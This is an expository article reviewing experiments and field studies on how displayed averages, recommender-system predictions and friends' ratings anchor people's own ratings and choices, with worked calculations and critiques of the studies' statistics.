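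False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also prompted other users to add up-votes. The two effects cancelled out, so final scores did not fall. Sinan Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence and tend to correct it. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence at Microsoft Research, suggested that the site's users may simply be generous, in which case other sites might not show the same pattern.

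Within the site, stories about politics, business, and culture and society produced herding, but those about economics, IT, "fun" and general news did not. Muchnik and colleagues also found that herding depended on whether users were seeing the opinions of friends or of enemies. In two other large experiments with random votes on social media, an up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 per cent on average but did not raise those of comments.

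A 25 per cent gain is much larger than the model's tiny errors, but the two are hard to compare. If a site's score is up-votes minus down-votes, as on Reddit, later votes do not dilute an early one as they do in an average. A news comment also probably collects votes for only a short time, whereas restaurants collect ratings for years, so a single false rating should affect a restaurant's average less.

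### Altered predictions for films and television

Laboratory experiments measure how the number on the screen affects the next person's rating, which is one step of the loop. The early experiments used a recommender system's personalised ratings. The system uses people's ratings to make later predictions, so this loop resembles the one on a review site.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film recommendation site MovieLens to re-rate films. According to Sami's lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), users gave the same rating as before about 60 per cent of the time, and more often when the screen showed an accurate prediction. For some films, the researchers showed a "prediction" that was the user's old rating raised or lowered by one star. New ratings tended to move in the same direction, although users could detect systems that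 manipulated their predictions.

Each person's old rating served as the baseline, so the researchers knew roughly what that person would have said without the false prediction. But people were rating films from memory. Someone who half remembers a film might reasonably use the prediction as a reminder, while a diner who has just finished her meal doesn't need one.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed the memory problem. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, with half stars allowed. Just before or just after the episode, most of them saw a rating that the system supposedly predicted they would give. It was actually 1.5 or 4.5, chosen at random. Some people read that the system was in early development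 and its prediction was tentative. The table shows the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

| Prediction | Rating after seeing 4.5 | Rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| Shown after the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Shown before the episode, system in testing | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The two predictions were 3 stars apart, so gaps of 0.70 and 0.55 correspond to anchoring indices of 0.23 and 0.18 (calculated from means instead of medians). By the formula for two opinions, someone who has just had the experience and is slightly unsure how to express it in stars should give a reliable score a weight of only about 0.09. These predictions contained no information, although the viewers did not know that.

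Whether people saw the number before or after the episode made no significant difference. If the number had changed how they experienced the episode, it should have had more effect on those who saw it first. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the number influences people when they choose their star rating. In research by Biele and colleagues, brain scans and choices suggested that a recommendation can make an option feel more rewarding, but this experiment showed no sign of that. With only about 30 people in each group, though, it could have missed a modest change in enjoyment.

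The researchers also conclude that the pull depends on how reliable people think the system is, because the gap was significant for the ordinary system and not for the one in testing. But the two gaps, 0.70 and 0.25 stars, differ by 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If people had given the system in testing less weight, both averages should also have been closer to 3.22, the average for people who saw no prediction. Instead, people who saw 1.5 gave almost the same rating under either description, and those who saw 4.5 from the system in testing averaged below 3.22.

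A second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender system to predict each person's rating for a show they had not seen. The researchers then displayed the true prediction, a number 1.5 stars higher or lower, or no number. People who saw the higher number rated their show 0.52 stars higher, relative to the true prediction, than people who saw the lower one, which is an anchoring index of 0.17. People who saw the true prediction gave the same ratings as people who saw no number, which makes sense because the true prediction was probably close to the rating they would have given anyway.

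In the third experiment, 61 people rated 40 jokes, each shown with a predicted rating. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of the predictions by between half a star and 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved roughly in proportion to the alteration, by about 0.35 stars for every star. The correlation between alteration and movement averaged 0.37 but varied widely from person to person, from −0.27 to 0.87.

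These experiments give estimates of *a* between about 0.17 and 0.35 for predictions that people have no special reason to doubt, so the model's 0.3 is towards the top of the range. A public average may affect ratings differently from a personal prediction. *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, by the same team, compares the two.

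Anchoring also makes recommender systems look more accurate than they are, because designers often measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the ratings that users later enter. If a system predicts 4.0 for a film that a user would have given 3.0, and she moves 30% of the way towards the prediction, she enters 3.3. The designers then record an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1.0, although the prediction is just as bad. Her 3.3 also goes into the data for later predictions. In Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Jesse Bockstedt warns that errors which enter a system this way will reproduce, and that companies could exploit the effect to steer customers towards more expensive products.

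### A group average that carries no information

A real average usually contains some information about the restaurant, so some of its influence is reasonable. *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) used a task in which the group's average gave no useful information. The online experiment had 246 participants, about 50 in each of five conditions.

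Participants rated a product's quality by moving a slider. The screen marked a band on the slider, and participants knew that the true quality was equally likely to be anywhere inside it. They earned more the closer their rating was to the true quality, so the best rating was always the middle of the band. They did this for 12 rounds without feedback, and the screen showed no numbers.

In one condition, participants saw no suggested rating. In three others, they saw a suggestion at the top of the slider, at the bottom, or at the average rating their own group of five had given in the previous round. They could accept the suggestion or enter a different rating. The computer drew a new band each round, so the previous round's average gave no information about the current one. In a fifth condition, participants did the same task, but it was described only as moving the slider to the middle,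 with no mention of quality or ratings.

The table shows how far above the middle people's answers were on average, as a percentage of the width of the band.

| Condition | Distance above the middle |
|---|---|
| Plain slider task | 0.1 |
| Rating, no suggestion | 2.7 |
| Rating, low suggestion | 4.9 |
| Rating, high suggestion | 5.8 |
| Rating, group average | 6.9 |

People rated a little too generously even with no suggestion. High suggestions and group averages raised ratings significantly further, but low suggestions didn't lower them. The effects were small, only 3 or 4 per cent of the band's width compared with no suggestion.

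Oezcelik and Tolksdorf also estimated how far people moved from the middle of the band towards the group average. Overall, people moved about 8 per cent of the way, and about 10 per cent when the average was above the middle. When it was below the middle, they moved only about 2 per cent of the way, which was not significantly different from zero. In the model, a was about 0.08 for an average that deserved no weight. The estimates exclude people who accepted the suggestion unchanged, who may have been the most influenced, but the researchers report that including them does not change their results.

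After the task, people who had seen suggestions said how helpful and informative these were and how much they had used them. The researchers turned the answers into a trust score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.37 for group averages, 0.25 for low suggestions and 0.19 for high ones. People therefore trusted a worthless number more when it came from their group. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf suggest that people may overvalue an average that includes their own rating, or may assume that a crowd must know something.

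They then tested whether the people who trusted the group average were the ones who followed it. By their estimates, someone with a trust score of 0 would move about 4 per cent of the way towards the average, and someone with a score of 1 about 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that the average's effect came largely from people who placed high trust in it. However, the 11-point difference was not statistically significant, with a standard error of 6. A joint test was significant, but it shows only that a person with complete trust would move towards the average, not that they would move further than someone without trust.

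The trust questions also came last, so following the average may have raised people's trust in it, as may have happened with the advice in Wang and Du's study. The evidence that trust strengthens the effect of a useless average is therefore suggestive at best. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2025) report the same pattern for high, low and group suggestions in the summary of a revised version, *Visual and Social Anchoring in a Framed Online Rating Experiment*. They write that the upward bias is greater in a social context, where people trust the suggestions more. The 2023 summary included the stronger claim that trust explains the bias.

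### Do high scores pull harder than low ones?

Random up-votes and high suggestions raised ratings, but random down-votes and low suggestions did not lower them. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf cite similar findings by Thorsteinson and colleagues for ratings of people's performance at work. If high and low averages influenced ratings equally, the effects on satisfied and dissatisfied diners would cancel out over time, and the average would slowly approach the diners' true average opinion. If this asymmetry is general and only high averages influence ratings, the average will stay too high however many people rate.

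For instance, suppose diners' opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star, and each diner moves her rating 30% of the way towards the displayed average only if that average is above her opinion. The average then settles about 0.14 stars above the diners' true average opinion. Collecting more ratings will not correct this, because diners whose opinions are below the displayed average keep raising their ratings, while those above it don't lower theirs.

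The experiments on television shows do not support a general asymmetry between the effects of high and low predictions. In the experiment with a single comedy, a false prediction of 1.5 lowered ratings significantly, while a false 4.5 did not raise them significantly. But people who saw no prediction gave the show 3.22 on average, so the 1.5 was further from their view than the 4.5. Viewers who saw the number before the episode moved similar fractions of the way towards it, 0.26 for the 1.5 and 0.20 for the 4.5. In the experiment with a working recommender system, the effects were equal in both directions, although among the 102 people who happened to watch the same comedy, only the high number had a significant effect. Adomavicius and colleagues think that such differences depend on the particular show and average out over many shows.

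The asymmetry on the news site may arise because users can counteract a bad score. Someone who thinks a comment has an unfair down-vote can cancel it with one click, and users of that site already tended to vote comments up. According to Sami's summary of Cosley and colleagues, a scale with only "like" and "dislike" produces a positive bias. A diner who sees an unfairly low average on a five-star site could likewise enter 5 stars to compensate. Her rating would then move away from the average, which the model does not allow for.

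### A person's own previous rating

Bahník's discussion of scale distortion suggests that people may also anchor on the last rating they gave to something else. This effect can occur without a displayed average or other people.

Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, looked for anchoring in about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users and in a smaller set from a site called WikiLens. They say neither site showed users other people's votes. They first picked out films with average ratings below 2.0 or above 4.5, then looked at the next rating each user gave after rating one of them. On MovieLens, these next ratings averaged 2.72 after a low-rated film and 4.16 after a high-rated one.

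Nearly all of that 1.44-star gap comes from which films people rated next, rather than from anchoring. Ratings made after a poor film were only 0.05 stars below the rated film's own average, and those made after an excellent film were 0.03 stars above it. People evidently tend to rate films of similar quality in succession, perhaps because they work through lists of similar films.

The researchers also tested each user's whole series of ratings. More than 70 per cent of users had a positive correlation between one rating and the next, compared with less than half when the researchers shuffled each user's ratings into a random order. The correlation weakened slowly as more ratings came between the two. To adjust for differences between users and films, the researchers added a rating's distance from the film's average to its distance from the user's average. This sum still partly reflects the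 film's quality, so runs of similar films could produce a correlation. They say that other adjustments, including subtracting only the film's average, gave qualitatively the same results.

A correlation between successive ratings may not be due to anchoring. A user in a good mood may rate three films generously in one evening without the first rating affecting the others. MovieLens users may also have seen the site's personal predictions, since Cosley and colleagues experimented with those predictions on the same site.

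Even if people anchor on their own last rating, this should distort a restaurant's average only slightly. Some diners will have just rated a better restaurant and others a worse one, so their errors mostly cancel out. Errors from a displayed average don't cancel out, because everyone sees the same number.

### What a site can change

A site could display ratings in a way that influences people less. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested seven ways of displaying predicted ratings to people who were rating jokes. For some jokes, they showed a prediction one star above or below the one a working recommender system had made. The table gives the difference between people's ratings after raised and lowered predictions, which were two stars apart.

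| Display | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise bar | 0.49 |
| Vague bar | 0.48 |
| Two-way verdict | 0.45 |

Numbers shifted people's ratings more than graphical bars did, and the precision of either made no detectable difference. The two-way verdict, which reduces a prediction to one of two values, had the smallest effect. Even so, it moved ratings about 22% of the way towards the altered prediction, compared with 40% for a precise number. Less informative displays are also less helpful for choosing, so a site that used one would lose some usefulness and only partly reduce the effect.

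In a further experiment, the researchers varied both how people saw the prediction and how they entered their own rating. The gap was largest when the two formats matched, at 0.79 stars with numbers for both and 0.70 with graphics for both. It was 0.55 when people saw a number and answered on a graphic, and 0.49 when they saw a graphic and answered with a number. A site that displays its average as a bar could therefore ask for ratings as numbers, which would make the average harder to copy while still showing it to people who are choosing.

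None of the seven displays ranked restaurants without showing scores. Such a list would give people no number to copy, but the result for the two-way verdict suggests that it might still have some effect, because people who know a restaurant came top also know they are supposed to like it.

Hiding the score until the user has entered a rating looks like the most thorough remedy, since it should reduce *a* to nearly zero. These experiments did not test it directly, but the nearest evidence comes from jokes that participants rated without seeing a prediction. Their ratings differed from the system's hidden predictions by only 0.005 stars on average, so they showed no overall drift.

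But few people on a real site would rate a place without having seen its score. A diner often picks a restaurant because of its score, and hiding the score on the rating page doesn't make her forget it. In the television experiment, people who saw the number before the episode moved their ratings towards it at least as far as people who saw it afterwards, when it was fresh in their minds. To get uninfluenced ratings, a site would need reviewers who had never seen the score, such as people who came with friends or walked in off the street.

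A site can also leave the display alone and correct the ratings afterwards, an approach that the same team explored in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*. The model shows how such a correction could work in principle. Rearranged, it gives:

own view = (rating − a × displayed average) ÷ (1 − a)

If the site showed 4.5 and the diner entered 3.5, then with a = 0.3 her own view was about 3.1, and the site would use 3.1 in its average. To make this correction, the site has to record the score each person saw and know how strongly it pulled them. Individuals differed widely in the experiment with jokes, so an average value of a would be wrong for many people. If the diner had ignored the score and thought the meal deserved 3.5, the correction would take 0.4 stars off an honest rating.

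## A trusted person against a public score: which weighs more

A review site may give a restaurant 4.5 stars when a friend who ate there last week would give it 3. Several researchers have studied which source influences people more. The public score had the larger effect in some studies, and friends' opinions did in others.

The findings conflict partly because the units differ. A public average changes by tenths of a star, while friends are counted in whole numbers, so a claim that scores outweigh friends means little without the number of stars and friends being compared. The studies also differ in timing, since some asked people to choose something they had not yet tried, while others examined the ratings people gave afterwards.

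### Stars against friends in an imagined choice

Abbassi, Aperjis and Huberman (2011), in *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?*, ran three online surveys with 350 valid responses each. In one, people imagined booking a hotel and choosing between two they liked equally. For each hotel, they saw the average rating from a large number of previous customers and the number of their own friends who recommended it. The hotel with the higher rating was always recommended by fewer friends, so people had to favour one source over the other.

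In another survey, the friends had a negative opinion of the hotel instead of recommending it. In the remaining survey, friends again gave recommendations, but people chose between two film trailers, where a bad choice wastes only a couple of minutes.

The researchers fitted a logit model, a standard formula that turns the differences between two options into a probability of choosing one of them:

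chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

d = s × (A's stars − B's stars) + f × (A's friends − B's friends)

The weight s measures the influence of one star, and f measures the influence of one friend. If the hotels have the same number of stars and friends, d is 0 and the chance is one half. Dividing s by f gives the number of friends needed to match one star.

| Survey | One star (s) | One friend (f) | Friends per star |
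|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, friends who recommend | 0.735 | 0.205 | 3.6 |
| Hotels, friends who criticise | 0.503 | −0.281 | 1.8 |
| Trailers, friends who recommend | 0.349 | 0.167 | 2.1 |

In the survey with recommended hotels, one extra star raises a hotel's chance of being chosen from 50 to 68 per cent, and one extra recommending friend raises it from 50 to 55 per cent. A hotel with 4 stars and two recommending friends is therefore chosen over one with 3 stars and four friends, but only 58 per cent of the time.

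Abbassi and colleagues conclude that a star has a much larger effect than a friend, which they consider reasonable because stars run only from 1 to 5 while the number of friends can go much higher. But a whole star is a very large gap between real options. Two restaurants a diner is choosing between are more likely to score 4.3 and 4.5. That gap adds 0.147 to d, and a single friend who recommends the 4.3 restaurant takes off 0.205, so the recommendation slightly outweighs the difference in ratings. By these weights, one recommending friend has the same effect as 0.28 stars, and one critical friend the same effect as 0.56. If most restaurants in a town score between 4.0 and 4.7, about two and a half recommending friends would offset the whole range.

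This calculation assumes that a 0.1-star difference has a tenth of the effect of a one-star difference. People may instead ignore a gap of 0.1, or treat 4.5 as a different class from 4.4, and the formula doesn't account for either possibility.

It makes sense for the number of friends to matter. In the earlier restaurant example, one friend's single visit was a less accurate guide than 400 reviewers, with an error variance of 1.10 against 0.50. If three friends have each been once and their errors are independent, their average has a variance of about 0.37, making it a better guide than the reviewers.

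The researchers also conclude that criticism from friends influences people more than praise. The friend weight was 0.281 for criticism and 0.205 for praise, but the difference is only about 1.9 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The weight of a star fell more clearly, from 0.735 to 0.503, when the friends were critical. Both weights were lower in the trailer survey, which the researchers attribute to people choosing more randomly when little is at stake.

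The greatest weakness of the surveys is that nobody's real friends had recommended anything. People saw only a number of friends, such as four, without names. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that the opinions of specific friends could have a different effect. The choices were also hypothetical, and the workers earned about ten cents each unless they won a bonus. The weights therefore measure how people respond to a count labelled "friends", which may be very different from how they respond to someone whose taste they know.

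### What people choose to watch

UCLA Anderson Review's *Streaming Choices* describes a study of real choices on an anime (Japanese animation) site. Ameri, Honka and Xie (2018) randomly sampled 5,000 users who had friends on the site and tracked which of 103 series they watched each week. They used a model to predict how much viewing of a series would rise if one of six quantities rose by 1 per cent.

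| A 1 per cent rise in | Across the whole site | Among the user's friends |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.60 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Number of ratings | 0.03 per cent | 0.27 per cent |
| Number of views | 0.49 per cent | 0.21 per cent |

The crowd influenced viewers mainly through how highly it rated a series and how many people were watching. Friends' average rating made almost no difference, but the number of friends who had rated or watched the series mattered. A viewer may learn from a friend's activity that the series exists, or that her circle will be talking about it, and either could influence her without her agreeing with the friend's verdict.

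The researchers conclude that feedback from the whole community is more effective. As with the hotels, that depends on the unit, and a small percentage for friends can still amount to a large effect. A 1 per cent rise is a realistic change in a site-wide average, but for someone with one friend who has rated a series, the smallest possible rise is to two friends, or 100 per cent. If the figure of 0.27 held for changes that large, the second friend would raise viewing by about 21 per cent. The site-wide average would have to rise by more than a third to do the same, for instance from 3.5 to 4.8 on a five-star scale. Stretching the model this far gives only a rough estimate, and the friends' figures could partly reflect shared taste, since friends on an anime site tend to like the same series.

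### Ratings after the experience

A diner who has eaten at a restaurant no longer needs anyone's help to choose it, though other people's ratings may still pull the one she enters. The model of a displayed average can include her friends:

rating = (1 − c − f) × own view + c × public average + f × friends' average

In this model, c is the weight of the crowd's rating and f is now the weight of friends' ratings. Both are weights on stars, so they are directly comparable. If she would have given 3.0, the site shows 4.5 and her friend gave 4.0, then weights of 0.2 and 0.1 bring her to 3.4. It is hard to estimate f from a site's records alone, because people make friends with others who like the same things, which sociologists call homophily. Friends' ratings would therefore agree even if nobody looked at anyone else's.

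Lee, Hosanagar and Tan (2015), in *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*, studied film ratings on Flixster, a site where users could see both the general average and their friends' ratings and reviews. Friends' ratings always led to herding. The crowd's ratings led either to herding or to its opposite, which the researchers call differentiation, depending on how popular the film was. A user who differentiates might see an average of 4.5 for a film she would have given 3.5, and enter 3.0 to show that she disagrees. Users were also less likely to herd on the crowd's ratings where social networking was present.

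"Always" describes the direction of friends' influence, not its size. The published summary does not rank the two sources by strength, so friends could have a small influence that never reverses while public ratings have a larger one that sometimes does. An earlier manuscript, which a university repository distributes under the published paper's cover page, reported that herding on friends was weaker than herding in general. The published version replaces it, but Wang, Zhang and Hann, whose own study of friends' ratings appears below, cite the research as evidence that public ratings have the greater influence. Readers can therefore find the same work cited on both sides.

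Lee and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings when more friends could see them. This social influence involves no anchor, because it depends on who will read the rating and not on a number anyone has entered. For example, a diner whose friends follow her reviews may rate every restaurant generously.

In *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings*, Sunder, Kim and Yorkston (2019) analysed ten years of data from an online community of board gamers, covering 44,108 people, more than 5,138 games and about 2 million observations. Both the crowd and friends influenced ratings, and the crowd had more influence on the average rater. As raters gained experience, the crowd's influence weakened and their friends' influence grew. When the crowd and friends disagreed about a game, experienced raters sided more with their friends.

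Sunder and colleagues therefore reach different answers for novices and experienced raters in the same data. The difference is reasonable if novices are unsure what a good game is like and use the average as a guide to the scale. Someone who has rated hundreds of games has less need for that guide, and may have learned that her taste differs from the typical player's. She has probably also found friends on the site with similar taste. Alternatively, the people who stay for years may be unusual from the start, and a simple comparison of novices and veterans would make that look like an effect of experience.

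### How much a friend's rating changes after the friendship begins

Wang, Zhang and Hann (2018), in *Socially Nudged*, separated influence from shared taste using data from a large Chinese site for books, films and music, which introduced a friends feature in February 2008. Anyone could look up anyone's ratings, but once two users became friends, the site prominently showed each of them the other's activity.

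Suppose Ana rates a novel and Ben rates it later. Ben has probably seen her rating in his updates if they are already friends, but probably not if they become friends only after he rates the book. Either way, they like each other's taste enough to become friends at some point, so shared taste should make their ratings equally similar in both cases. If ratings are more similar when the friendship came first, that is evidence of influence. The researchers compared 171,588 book ratings by 33,605 users in this way, allowing for how generous each user was and how good each book was.

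Friends' ratings were about 190 per cent more similar after the friendship began, but from a very small starting point. According to the fitted model, if Ana gives a novel 5 stars instead of 3, Ben's rating is about 0.05 stars higher if they are not yet friends and about 0.16 higher if they are. The friendship adds about a tenth of a star for a two-star change, so f is about 0.05.

A weight of 0.05 is close to what Ben's uncertainty about his own opinion could justify. With the earlier invented figures, someone slightly unsure how to express an experience in stars should give a friend's single rating a weight of about 0.04. People in the laboratory gave a recommender system's predictions much more weight, 0.17 to 0.35, but they saw a number just before rating. The site's average of 0.05 probably includes many users who never noticed a particular friend's rating.

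Wang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Long-standing friends were no more similar than recent ones, which counts against the idea that people first befriend those most like them. The result also held when the researchers compared the same pair of users before and after they became friends. Becoming friends did not change how the public average affected two users.

The influence was stronger when the two friends rated a book within ten days of each other. Because reading a book takes time, the researchers infer that users mostly saw the friend's rating after finishing the book and then adjusted their own. They attribute this to peer pressure rather than learning, since someone who has read a book does not need a friend's rating to know whether it was good. Influence was also stronger among users with fewer friends, and recent ratings had more effect than old ones.

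They also report that very negative ratings from friends have more influence than very positive ones. Friends' averages of 3 stars or below had a clear effect, while those above 4 did not. But the estimate for the positive ratings was too imprecise to show that the two effects differ. Unlike Sunder and colleagues, they found that experienced users were about as open to friends' influence as new ones. Users may not have had time to learn whose taste they shared, since the book data covered only about half a year after the site introduced friendships, compared with ten years for the board gamers.

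The paper's comparison between friends and the public is less secure than its result on friendship. In the model, users gave lower ratings when a book's public average was high compared with that book's usual level, so their ratings seemed to move away from the public average. The paper describes the two sources as equally strong in its results section but concludes that friends have disproportionately more influence.

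The figures do not show whether friends' ratings or the public average weighs more. The public average has a coefficient of −0.75, against 0.08 for friends' ratings after the friendship began. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation makes the public effect nearly four times as large as the friends' effect. But this comparison exaggerates the public effect, because most of the variation in public averages comes from differences between good and bad books, and the model has already removed those differences.

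Part of the negative coefficient may also come from the method, especially for books with few ratings. Suppose several enthusiasts rate a new novel first. They raise both the displayed average and the novel's overall level in the data. The next ordinary reader then appears to rate the book low in response to a high average, even if she never saw that average. The study is therefore good evidence that friends have a small influence on ratings, but weak evidence on whether that influence exceeds the public's.

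### Two numbers on one screen

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because researchers choose the numbers. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, compared in several experiments a public average with a personalised rating, such as "we think you'd rate this 4.5". Shown separately, the two had similar effects on people's own ratings. Shown together, they had no more effect than one alone, and the personalised rating dominated.

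For example, suppose a diner would have rated a restaurant 3.0, and seeing either a public average of 4.5 or a personal prediction of 4.5 would move her 30 per cent of the way there, to 3.45. If the effects added up, seeing both would bring her to 3.9, but the experiments suggest that she would still enter about 3.45. If the public average were 4.5 and the personal prediction 2.5, her rating would mostly follow the personal prediction.

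This behaviour makes sense because a recommender system usually builds its predictions from other people's ratings. The average therefore adds little new information, and someone who moved fully towards both numbers would count much the same evidence twice. The personalised rating also predicts how much the diner herself will like the meal, which is exactly what she is judging. That fits Hütter and Fiedler's finding that people use a number more when it concerns the item they are judging.

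A computer's personalised rating resembles a friend's advice in being meant for one person, but the diner has no relationship with the system, cannot ask for its reasons and need not worry about offending it. Wang and colleagues think peer pressure explains much of a friend's influence on ratings. If so, a computer's prediction lacks much of what makes friends influential. The experiments therefore show that a personalised rating can displace a public one, but they do not show that a friend's rating would do the same.

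A site might also limit anchoring by replacing displayed ratings with a list of top recommendations. When Adomavicius and colleagues tried this, it seemed to reduce or remove the bias, whereas the two-value verdict still moved people's ratings about a fifth of the way.

### Deciding whom to trust with money

A person buying from a stranger has to judge whether the seller will keep a promise, rather than how good something is. Bozoyan and Vogt (2016), in *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust*, asked 116 students in Zurich and Munich to imagine buying concert tickets from an unknown person in an online chat room and having to send the money first. In eight versions of the story, a friend of the buyer or a stranger entered the chat and either praised the seller or warned against him, based on personal experience or hearsay. In a ninth version nobody commented, and 35 per cent of the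 students said they would send the money. The table shows the percentages for the other eight.

| Comment on the seller | From a friend | From a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Good, from experience | 84 | 38 |
| Good, from hearsay | 58 | 31 |
| Bad, from hearsay | 6 | 11 |
| Bad, from experience | 3 | 4 |

A stranger's praise made no significant difference, even when the stranger claimed to have bought tickets from the seller. A friend's praise made a large difference, and a friend who had only heard that the seller was honest was more persuasive than a stranger who had dealt with him. Bozoyan and Vogt give a reason to doubt strangers, which is that they may be the seller's accomplices. A friend passing on hearsay may know less than the stranger, but she is probably not an accomplice.

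Warnings strongly reduced trust, whoever gave them. The researchers conclude that bad reports matter more than good ones, but that conclusion rests heavily on the results for strangers, whose praise had no effect while their warnings cut trust by 24 to 31 percentage points. A friend's good experience raised trust by 49 points, while a friend's bad experience lowered it by 32. The drop was almost as large as it could be, because only 35 per cent of students trusted the seller to begin with.

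These results do not show that people ignore public scores, because each comment came from one person. A single stranger in a chat room is easier to fake than an average from several hundred buyers, and buyers do value such averages. Ignat and colleagues cite a field experiment in which buyers paid 8.1 per cent more, on average, to a seller with a well-established online reputation than to a new seller of the same item. The students also never saw a friend's report and a stranger's report together, so the experiment did not test how they would resolve a conflict between the two.

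In *Digital Identity* (2018), Zloteanu, Harvey and colleagues studied public information about strangers, with no friends involved. They built an imitation of a site where hosts rent out rooms in their homes, and 124 people each decided whether to rent from each of ten hosts. Some saw only a photograph of the host, one of the room and a short description. Others also saw seven pieces of information about trust and reputation, such as a star rating, guest reviews and proof of identity. A third group could uncover any three of the seven.

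People with the bare profiles rented an average of 6.6 rooms out of ten, and those who uncovered three pieces of information rented 8.05. On a scale from 1 to 10, people with the bare profiles rated the hosts' trustworthiness at 6.4 on average, and both other groups rated it at about 7.5. When people could choose what to see, nearly 90 per cent of their selections included the star rating or the guest reviews, and 47 per cent included both.

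But the information people chose to see did not seem to matter much. In a further experiment with 189 people, profiles with the most popular combinations of three pieces led to about the same decisions as profiles with the least popular ones. Zloteanu and colleagues conclude that any three pieces produce the same positive effect. The evidence for this is indirect. No group saw bare profiles, so the experiment cannot show that the unpopular combinations raised trust at all. It does show that people's stated preference for star ratings is a poor measure of how much those ratings influence them.

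### A name, a score and a shared history

Personal trust usually comes from experience with someone, and Ignat and colleagues tested whether a score could replace the memory of it. Thirty people in groups of six played the trust game, sending money to partners who could return some of it. In the game's four versions, players saw nothing about their partner, a name such as "Mr. Black", a trust score between 0 and 1 that the software computed from the partner's earlier behaviour, or both the name and the score. Every pair met at least five times in each version.

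Players sent nothing in 33 per cent of rounds when they had no information. That fell to 9 per cent with names, 14 per cent with scores and 13 per cent with both. In all three of these versions, the average share of their money that players sent was about 24 percentage points higher than without information. A name let players remember how a partner had treated them, and a score summarised that treatment. Having both brought no further gain, so names and scores appear to have served the same purpose.

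The players also responded to the score's value. When the software displayed it, differences between partners' trust scores accounted for more than 60 per cent of the differences in how much people sent on average, and low scores led to low amounts. A reputation score that the researchers calculated afterwards accounted for 31 to 40 per cent. As Ignat and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison unfairly favours the trust score, because the players saw only that score. The experiment therefore compares two forms of personal trust and doesn't show how much a public score would have influenced the players. With only 30 players, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the effects of names and scores.

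Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, came closer to that comparison with three laboratory markets. In the first, buyers and sellers were strangers with no information about each other. In the second, buyers could see feedback on a seller's past dealings with other people, as on many shopping sites. In the third, the same people traded with each other repeatedly.

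Feedback made the market of strangers work substantially better, but it did not reproduce the effects of repeated dealing. When the same two people meet again, each benefits from the trust they have built. In the market with feedback, much of the benefit goes to others, which Bolton and colleagues describe as a kind of public goods problem. Suppose trying an unknown seller costs a buyer €2 on average in bad deals, and knowing whether a seller is honest saves €1 on each later purchase. A buyer who will make five more purchases from the same seller loses €2 and saves €5. A buyer who will never return also loses €2, but his feedback saves the next five customers €1 each. Buyers would therefore all prefer to wait for other people's feedback, but if they all wait, nobody leaves any.

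Competition can reduce the difference between these markets. When buyers can choose among several sellers, a seller with poor feedback loses customers much as he would lose a disappointed regular, and most of the advantage of repeated dealing disappears. A good public record can then largely replace personal trust. However, this finding concerns how well a market works and does not show how much weight a buyer gives to a score when a friend disagrees with it.

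### Why the answers differ

The studies measured different judgements and gave "friend" and "public score" different meanings.

| Study | Judgement | Sources compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbassi and colleagues | Imagined choice of hotel or trailer | Average stars; number of friends | One star equals 1.8 to 3.6 friends |
| UCLA Anderson Review | Which series to watch | Whole site; friends on the site | Site-wide rating strongest; friends matter through their number |
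| Lee and colleagues | Rating a film | Crowd's ratings; friends' ratings | Friends always attract; crowd attracts or repels |
| Sunder and colleagues | Rating a board game | Crowd's ratings; friends' ratings | Crowd stronger on average; experienced raters follow friends |
| Wang and colleagues | Rating a book | Friends' ratings before and after friendship; public average | Friends have a small pull; comparison with the public unclear |
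| Adomavicius and colleagues | Rating in the laboratory | Public average; personalised rating | Equal alone; personalised rating dominates together |
| Bozoyan and Vogt | Imagined purchase of tickets | One friend's report; one stranger's report | Only friends' praise counts; anyone's warning does |
| Zloteanu and colleagues | Imagined rental of a room | Kinds of public information | More trust with information; kind matters little |
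| Ignat and colleagues | Sending money to a partner | Partner's name; personal trust score | Equal effects that do not add up |
| Bolton and colleagues | Buying in a laboratory market | Repeated dealing; public feedback | Feedback helps, but much of the benefit goes to others |

Whether people judge before or after an experience explains much of the pattern. Before a choice, they lack information, and a public average supplies a lot of it, so the crowd's rating strongly affected which hotel people picked and which series they watched. Afterwards, they know what they thought and have less use for strangers' opinions, but a friend's opinion still matters because the friend may see their rating. This would explain why friends always influenced film ratings in the same direction while the crowd did not. The board gamers partly fit this explanation, since new players still had something to learn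 from the crowd after playing a game, and experienced players had less.

Timing cannot explain everything, since the ticket buyers also chose before they knew the outcome, and friends were far more persuasive there. The main reason is probably that their "public" was one anonymous person who might be lying, with no other opinions to offset an error or a lie. Fake reviews damage a public score the way an accomplice damages a chat room, so a score on a site with many fake reviews may have as little influence as the stranger did, if buyers suspect the reviews are fake.

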